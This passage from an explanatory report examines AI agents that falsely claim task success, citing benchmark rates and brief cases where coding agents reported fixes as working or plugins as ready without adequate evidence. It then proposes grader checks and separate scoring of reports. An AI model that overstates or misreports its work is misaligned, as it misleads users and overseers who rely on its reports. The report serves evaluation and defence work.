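| Park and Choi | Claimed improvement doesn't occur | 30 of 54 (56%) | All cycles of one constructed task |

Only the first row is drawn from ordinary work. Some of the other figures are much lower when successful runs are included. False successes made up 6.2% of all τ²-bench runs, and misleading reports 54.6% of all OverclaimBench runs. A developer who wants to know how often users receive a false report needs these lower figures. The share among failures is more useful for deciding how far to trust an agent that may have failed.

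### What a grader should check

A grader shouldn't give credit for a claim of completion. As in evidence-carrying termination, the grader should check each claim against evidence the agent didn't write. The cases here suggest three checks besides looking up whether the requested changes exist:

- **The evidence concerns the right version.** One coding agent reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version.
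- **The test supports the whole claim.** Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and said it should start normally. The user's next attempt hung.
- **The agent did the work it describes.** The tool log shows which files it opened.

A grader can check a claim of progress or completion by reading the run only if the run contains the evidence needed to check it. In Fei and colleagues' validation, a judge that could open the agent's files and run code agreed with human experts more closely than one that read only the transcript (κ of 0.75 against 0.53), although it also had more detailed instructions. When success depends on something outside the run, such as how customers respond, the grader has to wait until that outcome is measured.

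The measurement also has to match what the user wants. In Park and Choi's test, removing email verification counted as an improvement because more people signed up. The judge had rejected that change on the grounds that it would only add unverified accounts, and a real business might also prefer to keep verification.

Yang and colleagues recommend scoring an agent's report separately from its work. The early run on order 4471 should fail on the task but not be penalized for lying, because its message was true, though incomplete. A run that falsely claims to have made the cancellation should fail on both.

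The report score also has to reward useful disclosure, because otherwise an agent could avoid making false claims by reporting almost nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a grader with three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same task score, and the accurate one should get the highest report score.
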